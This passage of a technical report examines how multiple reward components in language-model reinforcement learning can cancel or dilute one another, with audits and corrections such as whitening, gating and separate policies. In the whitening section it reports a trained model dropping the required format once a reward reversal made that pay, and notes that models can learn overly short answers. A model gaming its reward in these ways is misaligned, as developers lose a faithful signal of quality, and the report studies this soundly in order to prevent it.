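In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The paper checked these estimates on answers from the model as it trained, against an answer key that was not used to compute the reward. Across 25,600 answers, the average gap between the estimates and the actual share of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so it did not drift noticeably. However, the run was short, the model was small (1.7 billion parameters), and correctness may be easier to judge than helpfulness or safety.

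Even without drift, testing on an unsuitable set of responses can mislead. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models' accuracy with how much they improved a language model in training. Accuracy on examples from the training prompts predicted those improvements much better than accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark. Reward models that were more accurate on RewardBench2 tended to produce smaller improvements.

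## How can cancellation be detected?

A developer can look for cancellation with five checks. The table lists them in a workable order.

| Check | Data needed | What it can miss | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each component's direction | Responses labelled for the target | Components that are right for the wrong reason | Predicting grades and diagnoses |
| Measure each component's influence | Saved scores, no labels | Whether the influence helps or harms | Country and university indices |
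| Compare the sum with its parts | The same labelled responses | Faults that several components share | Prediction studies, some reward experiments |
| Score matched pairs | Pairs that differ only in the target | Dilution | Single reward models, one sentiment classifier |
| Count lost updates in training | Logs with each reward recorded separately | Partial cancellation | Training runs, mostly with one reward |

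No published study appears to have run all five on one composite.

The example of one safety score and two style scores can serve as a test case once it has a target. Suppose the target is whether a careful reader would endorse the response, and that it correlates at 0.6 with the safety score and −0.2 with each style score. As before, the safety score correlates at −0.5 with each style score, and the style scores correlate at 0.5 with each other.

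### Testing each component's direction

Before looking at any data, the developer writes down, for each main type of prompt, whether each component should rise or fall as the target rises. If a higher safety score should mean a better answer on some prompts and a worse one on others, no single weight will suit both kinds of prompt.

The developer then measures the correlations separately for each type of prompt. In an earlier example, a safety classifier correlated with the target at 0.4 on 70% of prompts and at −0.4 on the rest. A random sample of 100 labelled responses would include only about 30 of the second type, so the correlation of −0.4 would be about two standard errors below zero. With 60 labelled responses of each type, it would be about three standard errors below zero.

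In the three-score example, the developer would probably expect all three scores to correlate positively with the target, but each style score correlates at −0.2. This is a warning sign but doesn't prove a fault. A regression of the target on all three scores gives coefficients of 0.7 for safety and 0.1 for each style score. Stylish responses do worse because they tend to be less safe, but among equally safe responses, the more stylish ones are slightly better. The style scores therefore have the right sign in the sum but too much weight.

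Labelled data can also make a component look better than it is. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which very negative texts also have more typos. A reward model that only penalises typos would seem to respond to sentiment. This correlation is useful for ranking similar texts, whatever its cause, but it will disappear once the language model stops making typos.

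### Measuring each component's influence

Developers can compute the effective weights next because this requires no labels. In the three-score example, the weights are 0 for safety and 0.5 for each style score, so the composite doesn't rise with safety.

Correlations should be calculated to match how the system uses the scores. Best-of-n and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the developer should first subtract each prompt's average score. Suppose easy prompts raise two scores equally, and these differences between prompts make up half of each score's variance. Scores that correlate at −0.8 among responses to the same prompt would then correlate at +0.1 across the whole dataset. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that GDPO depends on the correlations within each prompt's group, but they logged correlations only across whole training batches.

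For rules other than a weighted sum, the developer can use the correlation ratio, but it can miss the effect of a safety gate. Suppose a response's reward is its helpfulness score if it passes the gate and zero otherwise. Half the responses pass, and the average helpfulness score is zero both for those that pass and for those that fail. The average reward is then zero for both groups, so the gate's correlation ratio is zero, even though only responses that pass can receive a nonzero reward. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score leaves the helpfulness ranking unchanged, but if the scores have a standard deviation of 1, it raises the gate's correlation ratio to 0.93. The correlation ratio measures only a component's average effect, and a gate works by changing the effect of another component. The developer can measure that change by recalculating the rewards as if every response had passed.

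### Comparing the sum with its parts

The developer recalculates the composite on the same labelled responses, leaving out one component at a time, and compares each version with the target. No response needs to be scored again. For the three-score example, the table shows each version's gain in the target from best-of-16 selection, in standard deviations, assuming that the scores and the target are jointly normal.

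| Composite | Correlation with the target | Best-of-16 gain |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Both style scores | −0.23 | −0.41 |
| Safety and one style score | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Safety alone | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| All three, weighted 7, 1 and 1 | 0.62 | 1.09 |

The equally weighted sum performs far worse than the safety score alone, but better than the sum without the safety score. Removing one style score recovers only part of the loss because the remaining one has the same effect. With ten overlapping style scores, removing any one would change very little, so the developer should also remove correlated components as a group.

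*Ratings and rankings* mentions a similar check for published indices, in which analysts exclude variables or change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

Testing a training reward with one part removed requires retraining the model. *Don't Click That* (2026) did this with an evaluator meant to help web agents resist deceptive interfaces. Its reward penalized more serious mistakes more heavily and adjusted for the evaluator's confidence. The fatal error rate rose from 9.75% to 27.53% without the severity weighting and to 17.25% without the confidence adjustment. A reward based only on confidence gave a similar pass rate to the full reward but a fatal error rate of 12.37%, so a developer who looked only at the pass rate would have missed the difference. These results show that each part mattered, but not whether any parts opposed one another.

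### Building matched pairs

The most direct test for cancellation is to change only the target property in a response and see how each score moves. People can write these pairs of original and edited responses by hand, but a language model can produce thousands.

Its rewrites are imperfect, however. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses rewritten answers to train reward models, calls ideal counterfactual texts intractable and settles for approximations. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos while it was changing something else. Their solution is to rewrite each response twice:

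1. Ask the language model to change the property and nothing else.
2. Ask it to change the property back in the rewritten version.
3. Compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original.

Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so that change no longer affects the comparison.

To test the method, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect the reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which began with a consonant, scored −5.6, and so did its second, which began with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Across the whole dataset, the double rewrite gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added,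 while the other two methods became less accurate as the typos increased.

A repeat of the test used a sentiment classifier and 9,374 reviews, in which longer reviews were more often positive. Comparing long reviews with short ones suggested that length affected the classifier's score. Both rewriting methods estimated an effect near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger.

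Simple comparisons also gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did on several highly ranked reward models in use. One of these models was designed to correct another's preference for long answers. Double rewriting suggested that the corrected model had improved less than it first appeared to, and might have started penalising complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

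Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect under two conditions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the property. The first condition may fail in the cleaning-products example. A plain warning names two products and a gas, so it will usually be longer than a vague one. Rewriting towards "plain" therefore adds words and rewriting towards "vague" removes them, so the two rewrites still differ in length. The developer can check for this by comparing the lengths of the two rewrites in each pair.

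Reber and colleagues tested one scoring model at a time, but the same pairs can be run through every component of a composite. In a weighted sum, the change in the composite is the sum of the weighted changes in its components.

### How much of the change survives addition?

Let dᵢ be the change in component i's weighted score between the two texts in a pair. Numerical analysts already have a measure of how much these changes cancel, called the condition number of a sum:

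C = (|d₁| + … + |dₖ|) / |d₁ + … + dₖ|

*Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) uses C to identify sums that are hard to compute accurately because large positive and negative numbers may cancel. C is 1 when all the changes have the same sign, and it grows as they cancel. When they cancel exactly, the net change is zero and C is undefined.

The fraction is easier to use in an audit if it is inverted and the net change keeps its sign. The result is the share of the movement that remains after the scores are added. A negative share means that the composite moves the wrong way. In the three-score row below, each score's change is assumed to equal its correlation with the target.

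| Example | Changes in the components | Net change | Sum of absolute changes | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague to plain warning | +0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| The same, with a stricter safety score | +0.6, −0.7 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.08 |
| Three-score example | +0.6, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| One useful score and four length scores | +1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The condition number also shows how precisely the developer needs to measure the changes. In the second row it is 13, so a 5% error in each component's change could produce an error of up to 65% in the net change.

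The last row is the earlier example of dilution. Nothing cancels, because both texts in a matched pair have the same length. The developer can detect dilution by also dividing the net change by the composite's standard deviation across ordinary responses. In that example, each of the four length scores is −1 for a short response and +1 for a long one. If half of ordinary responses are long, and half contain a plain warning regardless of length, the composite's standard deviation is about 4, so the net change of 1 is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

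Random changes in the scores increase the sum of absolute changes even when they average out to zero. The developer should therefore average each component's change over many pairs before calculating the share, but do so separately for each type of prompt. If the types are combined, a safety score that rises on one type and falls on another could appear not to respond.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, checks whether the terms in a reward conflict. For each term, it takes matched pairs of responses that differ on that term and averages the differences in the model's internal activations to get a direction. It then compares the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed. It counts a cosine below −0.3 as a conflict and treats terms with a cosine between −0.2 and 0.2 as unrelated.

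The library compares the terms' directions with each other, not with the target. In the earlier example of two scores, t + s and −t + s, the directions have a cosine of zero if t and s are perpendicular and equally long. The library would then classify the terms as unrelated, even though adding them removes the target, t, completely.

### Counting lost updates in training

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often every response in a GRPO group gets an advantage of zero because their total rewards are equal. Its Advantage Collapse Rate is the share of groups in a batch whose total rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold, typically 0.000001. The rate was between 28% and 45% when models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics.

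Across 245 training setups, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. The setups differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, so the relationship may arise partly because small models get every answer wrong on hard problems and also finish with low accuracy.

When correctness is the only reward, the responses in a collapsed group are either all right or all wrong. With several rewards, a group can collapse because its responses earned identical scores on every reward, or because their scores differed but cancelled, as they did for the email agent. To detect cancellation, the developer should separately count the groups in which at least one reward varies but the total does not.

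*CIGPO* (2026) shows that groups can have zero advantages without any cancellation, so the overall count can mislead. In the paper, a model learns to answer questions by reading evidence over several turns. At step 200 of a GRPO run, every group had zero advantages and the average reward was exactly −2. The paper attributes this to format violations that gave all the responses in a group the same reward, so changing the weights would not have helped.

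Even the more specific count misses partial cancellation. Rewards of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.99) give totals whose standard deviation is about 0.006, well above the threshold, although almost all the variation has cancelled. A better measure is the variance of the total divided by the sum of the rewards' own variances. This ratio is 1 when the rewards are uncorrelated and 0.00005 in this example.

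That ratio can understate correlation when one reward has a much larger scale than the rest. In the example from *CorrGRPO* where two rewards are nearly identical and a third has most of the variance, the ratio is 1.07, which looks like almost no correlation. When the three rewards are standardised, the ratio is 1.80.

A developer can also measure the share of correct responses that receive negative advantages. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen when other rewards are added to the correctness reward. It cannot happen with a 0-or-1 correctness reward alone, because a correct response never scores below the group's average. The share therefore shows how often the other rewards outweigh correctness, which is sometimes deliberate, as with a penalty for very long answers.

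*GD²PO* calculates the share of the signal that remains after addition for each response, using the response's advantages on the separate rewards instead of changes between matched pairs. It excludes responses whose share is 0.8 or less in most of its experiments with this measure. When two advantages have opposite signs, the share exceeds 0.8 only if one is more than nine times the other in magnitude.

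The paper also tracks how many responses have a positive advantage on one reward and a negative advantage on another. In tool calling, this conflict faded quickly for some models and lasted longer or peaked later for others. It persisted throughout training when the rewards came from a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model.

That is the closest published measurement to the problem in this report, but many such conflicts would occur by chance. Two unrelated rewards whose advantages are equally likely to be positive or negative disagree on half of all responses. Among three such rewards, at least two disagree on 75% of responses. This may partly explain why *GD²PO* found more conflict early in training with three tool-calling rewards than with two. A conflict can also be a genuine trade-off between the rewards.

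In the three-score example, logging each reward's correlation with the advantage would reveal the cancellation, because the correlation for safety would be close to zero. None of the counts of zero advantages would reveal it. The standardised sum has a variance of 2, so the model still gets plenty of training signal, but that signal reflects style.

### Two summary numbers: the angle and kappa

Olaleye and colleagues propose two numbers that summarise how correlation changes a weighted sum. Both use the correlation matrix Σ of the rewards and the nominal weights w.

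The first is the angle between two lists of weights, w and Σ^(1/2)w. The original sum has weights w, and the same sum has weights Σ^(1/2)w when it is written in terms of the decorrelated rewards described earlier. The angle measures how far the two lists differ. In the three-score example, equal weights of 1, 1 and 1 become 0.47, 0.94 and 0.94, which gives an angle of 15.8°.

The second number, kappa, is the variance of the sum divided by the variance it would have if the rewards were uncorrelated:

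κ = wᵀΣw / (w₁² + … + wₖ²)

Kappa is above 1 when the rewards mostly reinforce each other and below 1 when they mostly offset each other. The table gives both numbers for the tool-calling rewards that Olaleye and colleagues measured and for three invented examples. The last column is calculated from the correlations.

| Rewards or scores | Angle | Kappa | Smallest effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
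| Tool calling, two rewards | 9.6° | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Tool calling, three rewards | 16.0° | 1.95 | 0.15 |
| Tool calling, four rewards | 20.7° | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| Three-score example | 15.8° | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same, with style scores correlated at 0.95 | 17.5° | 0.97 | 0 |
| Earlier cancellation case, two components | 0° | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Neither number reliably detects cancellation. The angle is almost the same for the three tool-calling rewards and the three-score example, but all three tool-calling rewards have positive effective weights, while safety in the three-score example does not. With two equally weighted components, the angle is zero whatever their correlation.

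With equal weights, kappa depends only on the average correlation between components, so positive and negative correlations can offset each other. When the correlation between the style scores rises from 0.5 to 0.95, kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.97. This is almost the value for uncorrelated scores, yet safety still has an effective weight of zero. Calculating the effective weight of every component requires no extra data and would show the problem in both cases.

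Effective weights can't reveal the cancellation in the last row either. That takes labels or matched pairs.

Olaleye and colleagues suggest calculating both numbers from a few dozen steps of logged rewards before the main training run. They call this proposal untested, give no threshold for the angle, and ran no experiments with reward models or safety rewards.

They also warn against combining all the reward functions into one function that returns their sum. This mistake would make the audit impossible because the training program would receive and log only the sum, not the separate scores needed to calculate correlations or effective weights.

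### Monitoring after the first audit

Because components and responses can both drift, a developer needs two sets of data to tell which has changed. The first is a fixed reference set of saved responses, including matched pairs and labelled examples. The developer rescores it at regular intervals and whenever a component or its underlying model is updated. The saved responses never change, so any change in their scores comes from the components. The second is a rolling window of the most recent responses from training or use. If the correlations shift in the window but not in the reference set, the responses have probably changed.

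The reference set needs new examples from time to time, because a component can score the old texts exactly as before and still fail on a kind of response that the model has recently started to produce.

Small samples make stable correlations appear to drift. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of a correlation measured on n independent responses is about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.18 for 32 responses and 0.05 for 400. In the three-score example, the true effective weight of safety is zero, but 95% of estimates from 32 responses would fall between about −0.25 and 0.25. With 400 responses, the range would be about −0.07 to 0.07.

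Real logs can be noisier than this. Olaleye and colleagues used 32 responses per step, four for each of eight prompts. They point out that similarity between responses to the same prompt can reduce the effective sample size by a factor of up to the number of responses per prompt. In the worst case, the 32 responses here would be equivalent to eight independent ones, and the standard error would be 0.38. The variance of the estimate can also be several times larger than the usual formula gives when rewards are 0 or 1 and almost all or almost none of the responses earn a 1.

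Combining batches reduces the noise but delays the warning. Olaleye and colleagues used a moving average that gave each new batch a weight of 1%. In one mathematics run, the correlation between the accuracy and format rewards fell from about 0.98 at the start to about 0.41 by step 50. The moving average was still at least 0.60 at that step, unless some batches had negative correlations. Plotting a shorter window beside the moving average helps developers see such drops sooner.

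Composites with many components also produce more false alarms. Ten components form 45 pairs, so if the developer investigates every correlation that moves outside its 95% range, about two per window will be false alarms. A limit of three standard errors would cut this to about one every eight windows. The developer can also confirm an alarm on a fresh sample before changing any weights.

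## Which corrections work, and what can each one break?

Once an audit has found a fault, the developer can change the weights, merge components or replace the plain sum with another rule. Several methods set new weights using only the correlations between components. These methods need no labels, but they cannot distinguish a good component that has lost its influence from a bad one that should have none.

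### Five ways to reweight three scores

In the three-score example, safety correlates at −0.5 with each of two style scores, which correlate at 0.5 with each other. The target correlates at 0.6 with safety and −0.2 with each style score. As before, the scores and the target are jointly normal. The table shows how five corrections change the sum, with gains in standard deviations. Only the ratios between the weights matter.

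| Correction | Weights on safety, style A, style B | Correlation of safety with the sum | Correlation of each style score with the sum | Best-of-16 gain in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Penalty on absolute correlations | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Whitening | 1.65, 1.18, 1.18 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Inverse-correlation weights | 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
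| Merging the style scores | 1, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Weights fitted to labels | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.32 | 1.09 |

Whitening, inverse-correlation weights and merging all help here because they give safety more weight relative to style, and safety is the best predictor of the target. They would produce the same weights if safety were the worst predictor. Suppose the target correlated at −0.3 with safety and 0.5 with each style score. The equally weighted sum would then correlate at 0.49 with the target, and the three corrections would lower this to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.30, respectively. A developer should therefore check whether each component correlates positively or negatively with the target before using any of these corrections.

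### Inverse-correlation weights

Beauducel and Kock multiply the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix, as in the formula given earlier, to make each component's correlation with the composite proportional to its intended weight. They demonstrate this on simulated data with five components, two of which have twice the intended weight of the others. The squared correlation of each heavier component with the composite should therefore be four times as large as that of each lighter one. In an ordinary weighted sum, this ratio held when all the components correlated about equally, but not when the correlations varied widely. With the new weights, it held in both cases.

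In the three-score example, this method gives every score the same correlation with the sum. The effective weights still differ, at 45% for safety and 27% for each style score, because an effective weight also depends on the number that multiplies the score. Weights in the proportions 1.5, 1 and 1 would equalise the effective weights instead of the correlations.

The method needs only saved scores, but it can produce negative weights, as in the earlier example where equal influence required weights of −1, 1 and 1. The weights are also unstable when two components are near duplicates. Suppose x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.95, and x₃ correlates at 0.30 with x₁ and 0.35 with x₂. The method gives x₁ and x₃ equal weights and x₂ a weight of zero. If the 0.30 and 0.35 are swapped, x₁ gets the zero weight instead. A difference of 0.05 is about one standard error for a correlation measured on 400 responses.

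### Merging overlapping scores

A developer who knows that two scores measure the same thing can average them, standardise the average and treat it as one component. In the three-score example, the sum then has two components, each with an effective weight of 0.5. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicates, such as two reward models trained on similar data.

Correlations alone cannot show whether two scores should be merged. If style A measures clarity and style B measures politeness, merging reduces the credit for each, which the developer may not want. Running matched pairs through both scores before merging is also useful, because if the scores respond to the target in opposite directions, they will cancel inside the merged score, and a later audit of the composite's components will not detect the cancellation.

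Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, reduce overlap automatically. They trained a model at Alibaba to answer medical questions, with rewards for honesty, helpfulness, user approval and formatting, among others. At each step, they multiply each reward's weight by

1 / (1 + |C₁| + |C₂| + …)

where C₁, C₂ and so on are that reward's correlations with the other rewards in the current batch.

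This works well when the correlations are positive. If safety were uncorrelated with the two style scores, and the style scores had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, the factors would be 1, 0.51 and 0.51, almost the same weights that merging would give. But because the formula uses absolute values, it also treats negatively correlated scores as redundant. In the three-score example, each score's absolute correlations with the other two add up to 1, so every score gets the same factor, 1/2, and safety still has no influence.

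The penalty can make the fault worse. If the two style scores were uncorrelated with each other, safety would get a factor of 0.50 and each style score 0.67. Best-of-16 selection would then lower safety by about 0.43 standard deviations, whereas equal weights would leave it unchanged. Dropping the absolute values would not fix this, because the denominator for safety would be 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

The redundancy penalty is one of three factors in the method. The second gives more weight to rewards on which the model is far below a set goal, and the third to rewards on which it looks unreliable. When Xu and colleagues removed only the redundancy penalty, the user-approval score was lower, honesty improved more slowly and practicality declined late in training. They show these results as training curves, without final figures.

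Senior physicians also compared answers to 100 hard questions without knowing which version of the model wrote them. They preferred the full method's answers 32 times and an earlier version's 15 times, with 53 ties. They found 9 severe errors in the full method's answers and 21 in the earlier version's. This comparison tests all three factors together, so it can't show how much the redundancy penalty contributed.

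The earlier version adjusted the weights to give every reward an equal share of the total. Its scores fluctuated, and the model's use of image search collapsed between steps 200 and 400. This is weak evidence against equalising the rewards' influence, because the shares were calculated from each reward's average score, which has no effect on advantages.

### When whitening reverses a reward

Whitening applies the developer's weights to the decorrelated scores described earlier. Olaleye and colleagues turned it into a training method called WAS-PO. Each training step goes as follows:

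1. The model writes four responses to each of eight prompts, and the program standardises every reward across all 32 responses.
2. The program updates a moving average of the rewards' correlation matrix, Σ.
3. It multiplies the standardised rewards by Σ^(−1/2) to remove the correlations.
4. It applies the developer's weights, adds the results and standardises the sums across the batch to get the advantages.

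Whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative one. Suppose two rewards have weights a and b, with a larger than b, and correlate at ρ. The lighter reward's final multiplier is

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

This is negative whenever ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). That limit is 0.80 for weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3.

The reversal happens because the difference between two nearly identical rewards varies very little. Whitening greatly magnifies that difference by giving it as much variance as the rewards' sum. Since the developer gave one reward more weight, the magnified difference is added to the heavier reward and subtracted from the lighter one.

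Two equally weighted rewards never reverse, because the limit is 1 when the weights are equal. Whitening gives both the same multiplier, so the ranking doesn't change. With three equally weighted rewards, one can still reverse. For example, suppose x₁ has a correlation of 0.85 with both x₂ and x₃, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.45 with each other. Whitening then multiplies x₁ by −1.6 and the other two by 1.9, so a higher x₁ lowers the combined score.

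Olaleye and colleagues observed a reversal when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on format. Only correct answers that used a set phrase or put the answer in a box earned the format reward, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 near the start of training. At that correlation, the multipliers were 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, so a correct answer got a larger advantage without the format than with it. The table gives average rewards over three training runs.

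| Step | Correctness, WAS-PO | Format, WAS-PO | Correctness, GDPO | Format, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Dropping the format was easy because the answer checker used the last number in the response when the format was missing. The moving average then changed so slowly that the reversal stayed in force after the correlation itself had fallen below 0.55.

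Olaleye and colleagues propose an inversion index to detect reversals. It divides the size of the most negative multiplier by the largest positive one, and is zero if no multiplier is negative. The index was 0.69 early in the mathematics run. In the tool-calling runs, it was between 0 and 0.23 at the average correlations, but would have reached 1.01 with three rewards if every correlation had been at its highest logged value at once. The tool-calling runs did not collapse. The length reward, which was the most exposed to reversal, varied only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among responses that earned it, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. The index therefore detects a reversal but does not predict how much damage it will do, and the paper gives no threshold.

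### Whether whitening improves the model

In tool calling, WAS-PO raised the training reward with three or four rewards, but it did not raise accuracy on new prompts. Training reward in the table is the weighted average over 500 steps. Its maximum depends on the number of rewards, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Number of rewards | Measure | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
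| Two (7 runs) | Training reward | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
| Three (7 runs) | Training reward | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four (3 runs, 2 for accuracy) | Training reward | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 |
| | Held-out accuracy | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

The comparison with GDPO also mixes two changes, because WAS-PO adds whitening and standardises rewards across the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. The researchers tested batch standardisation without whitening, but only with two rewards. On the same three runs, the training reward was 0.986 for GDPO, 0.965 for batch standardisation alone and 0.972 for WAS-PO. This suggests that batch standardisation caused the shortfall with two rewards, but nobody has separated the two changes with three or four rewards.

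All these results come from one small model trained on small batches. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy. They advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer prevents its final weight from becoming negative. Setting negative multipliers to zero would be one simple guard, but they have not tested it.

*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another whitening method. It estimates correlations only among rewards that apply to the same task, which avoids inventing a correlation between a coding reward and a chat reward, for example. Its rewards were less correlated during training than GDPO's. Whitening is designed to lower correlations, so this result shows that the method worked as intended but does not show that the whitened rewards were better.

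### Gating

A gate stops points on an easy reward from making up for a failure on the main one. In Liu and colleagues' version, a response keeps its easy reward k only if its score on the main reward l reaches a threshold, and otherwise gets zero for k. The developer has to decide which reward takes priority, and that reward has to be reliable.

In the earlier group of 16 mathematics responses, GDPO gave −2.78 to the only answer over the length limit, which was correct, and −0.72 to each wrong answer. If only correct answers can earn the length reward, the long correct answer gets 0.11 and each wrong answer gets −1.82, so training no longer prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

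Liu and colleagues tested this gate on a 7-billion-parameter model. Averages in the table cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO with the gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
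| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO with the gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, the gate improved accuracy but also led to more long answers, and the model now did better on AIME than before training. With GRPO, the gate improved accuracy on AIME but not on average. The gate also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since each step down in the length weight, from 1 to 0.25, now produced more long answers.

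*What Broke & Why* reports that gating stopped the search model from raising its reward by getting worse, and recommends adding a gate rather than tuning the weights further. But the gate has to open often enough for the model to learn from it. If only 1% of responses are correct, a group of 16 contains no correct response 85% of the time, and every response in such a group gets zero on every gated reward. The search model avoided this because its correctness score gave partial credit. For harder tasks, the book suggests adding partial credit, starting with easier problems, or first training the model on example answers.

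Xu and colleagues use a softer gate in one of their rewards. It caps the points for important and extra content at twice the points for essential content, so a response that covers more of the essentials can earn more for everything else.

Gating also creates correlation between rewards. Suppose half of all responses are correct and 90% have the right format, regardless of correctness. The two rewards are then uncorrelated. If only correct responses can earn the format reward, the correlation rises to 0.90, which is high enough for whitening to reverse the format reward with either set of unequal weights discussed above. Using both corrections may therefore defeat the purpose of the gate, as happened in the mathematics run.

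### Thresholds and constraints

A threshold can also determine which responses are eligible. The system might discard every response with a safety score below 0.5, then choose the most helpful of the rest. Olaleye and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 2, a 2023 language model from Meta, combined helpfulness and safety reward models with a threshold rule instead of a weighted sum.

A safety threshold rejects any response that scores below it, however helpful the response is. This is useful when the safety score is right, but it makes a faulty score more harmful. In the cleaning-products example, the plain and vague warnings tied in the sum, but a threshold would discard the plain warning, which has a safety score of 0.2, and keep the vague one. With a threshold, drift that adds the same amount to every safety score can also change which response wins, because it can move responses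 across the threshold. If only 10% of responses pass, all 16 will fail about 19% of the time, so the system needs a fallback such as a standard refusal.

A developer can instead set a minimum for the average safety gain and choose the weights to meet it. Suppose the developer of the three-score system wants the highest possible style scores, as long as best-of-16 selection raises safety by at least 0.5 standard deviations on average. Weights of 1.42, 1 and 1 achieve this. This is still a way of choosing a weight, but the developer specifies a result instead of a trade-off. If the correlations drift, the weight has to change to keep safety at the required level.

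A program can adjust that weight automatically during training. Safe RLHF, which Olaleye and colleagues also mention, treats balancing helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained optimisation problem. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) caution in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that constrained training is often unstable and hard to optimise. A few responses can also remain very unsafe even when the average meets its limit. A threshold on each response would prevent this if the score were accurate.

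### Weights fitted to labels

If the developer has responses labelled for the target, regression can find the weights that best predict it. In the three-score example, these weights raise the target more than any correction that uses only correlations.

With 100 labelled responses, each style weight of 0.1 would have a standard error of about 0.1, so its estimate would have the wrong sign in about 15% of samples. These errors matter little here because safety alone does almost as well, and its large weight would be clear from the same data.

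Xu and colleagues found that a rough search for weights can be enough. One of their rewards adds points for essential, important and extra content and subtracts points for errors. They tried four sets of weights on pairs of answers that people had ranked.

| Weights on essential, important, extra, errors | Pairs ranked correctly for each pair ranked wrongly |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 3 |
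| 3, 1, 1, 3 | Slightly under 3 |
| 3, 2, 1, 3 | Slightly over 3 |

Equal weights gave the right result on about 67% of the pairs, and doubling the weight on essentials and errors raised this to about 75%. Larger weights made little difference, and the researchers kept weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2.

Weights fitted to a labelled sample may stop working once training changes the responses, especially if a weight is negative. For example, subtracting a length score can correct a reward model that favours long answers, but a language model trained on the combined score may learn to write answers that are too short. If a higher score from one component indicates a better response on some types of prompt and a worse response on others, the developer needs labels and weights for each type, and a reliable way to tell the types apart.

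### Separate policies for separate rewards

PRISM, a method from Liang and colleagues, trains a separate policy (a model's way of choosing what to write) for each reward instead of adding the rewards together during training. The policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix, a set of numbers placed after the prompt. One more policy learns what bad responses look like on any of the rewards.

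To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the system multiplies each reward policy's scores for the possible next tokens by a mixing weight, adds the results and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. Developers can change the mixing weights after training. In a tool-calling test with three rewards, raising one policy's weight to 0.55 and setting the others to 0.25 gave the best result on that policy's own measure each time.

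The researchers compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO, one that added the rewards and one that multiplied them. On two sets of science questions, the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model had a combined score for format and accuracy of 62.7 with PRISM, against 45.0 with the best alternative. Most of that gain came from format. On GPQA, the harder set, 81% of answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 28% with the best alternative, while accuracy was 33.0% against 30.8%.

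The gain on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was only 0.6 points. The paper reports a gain of 8.0 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this appears to be an error, because the paper gives the average of three GPQA figures as 58.45 when their mean is 47.62. Correcting the average reduces the gain to 2.6 points.

The test closest to the conflict between helpfulness and safety used reward-model scores. The table shows these scores for the 3-billion-parameter model on three sets of prompts.

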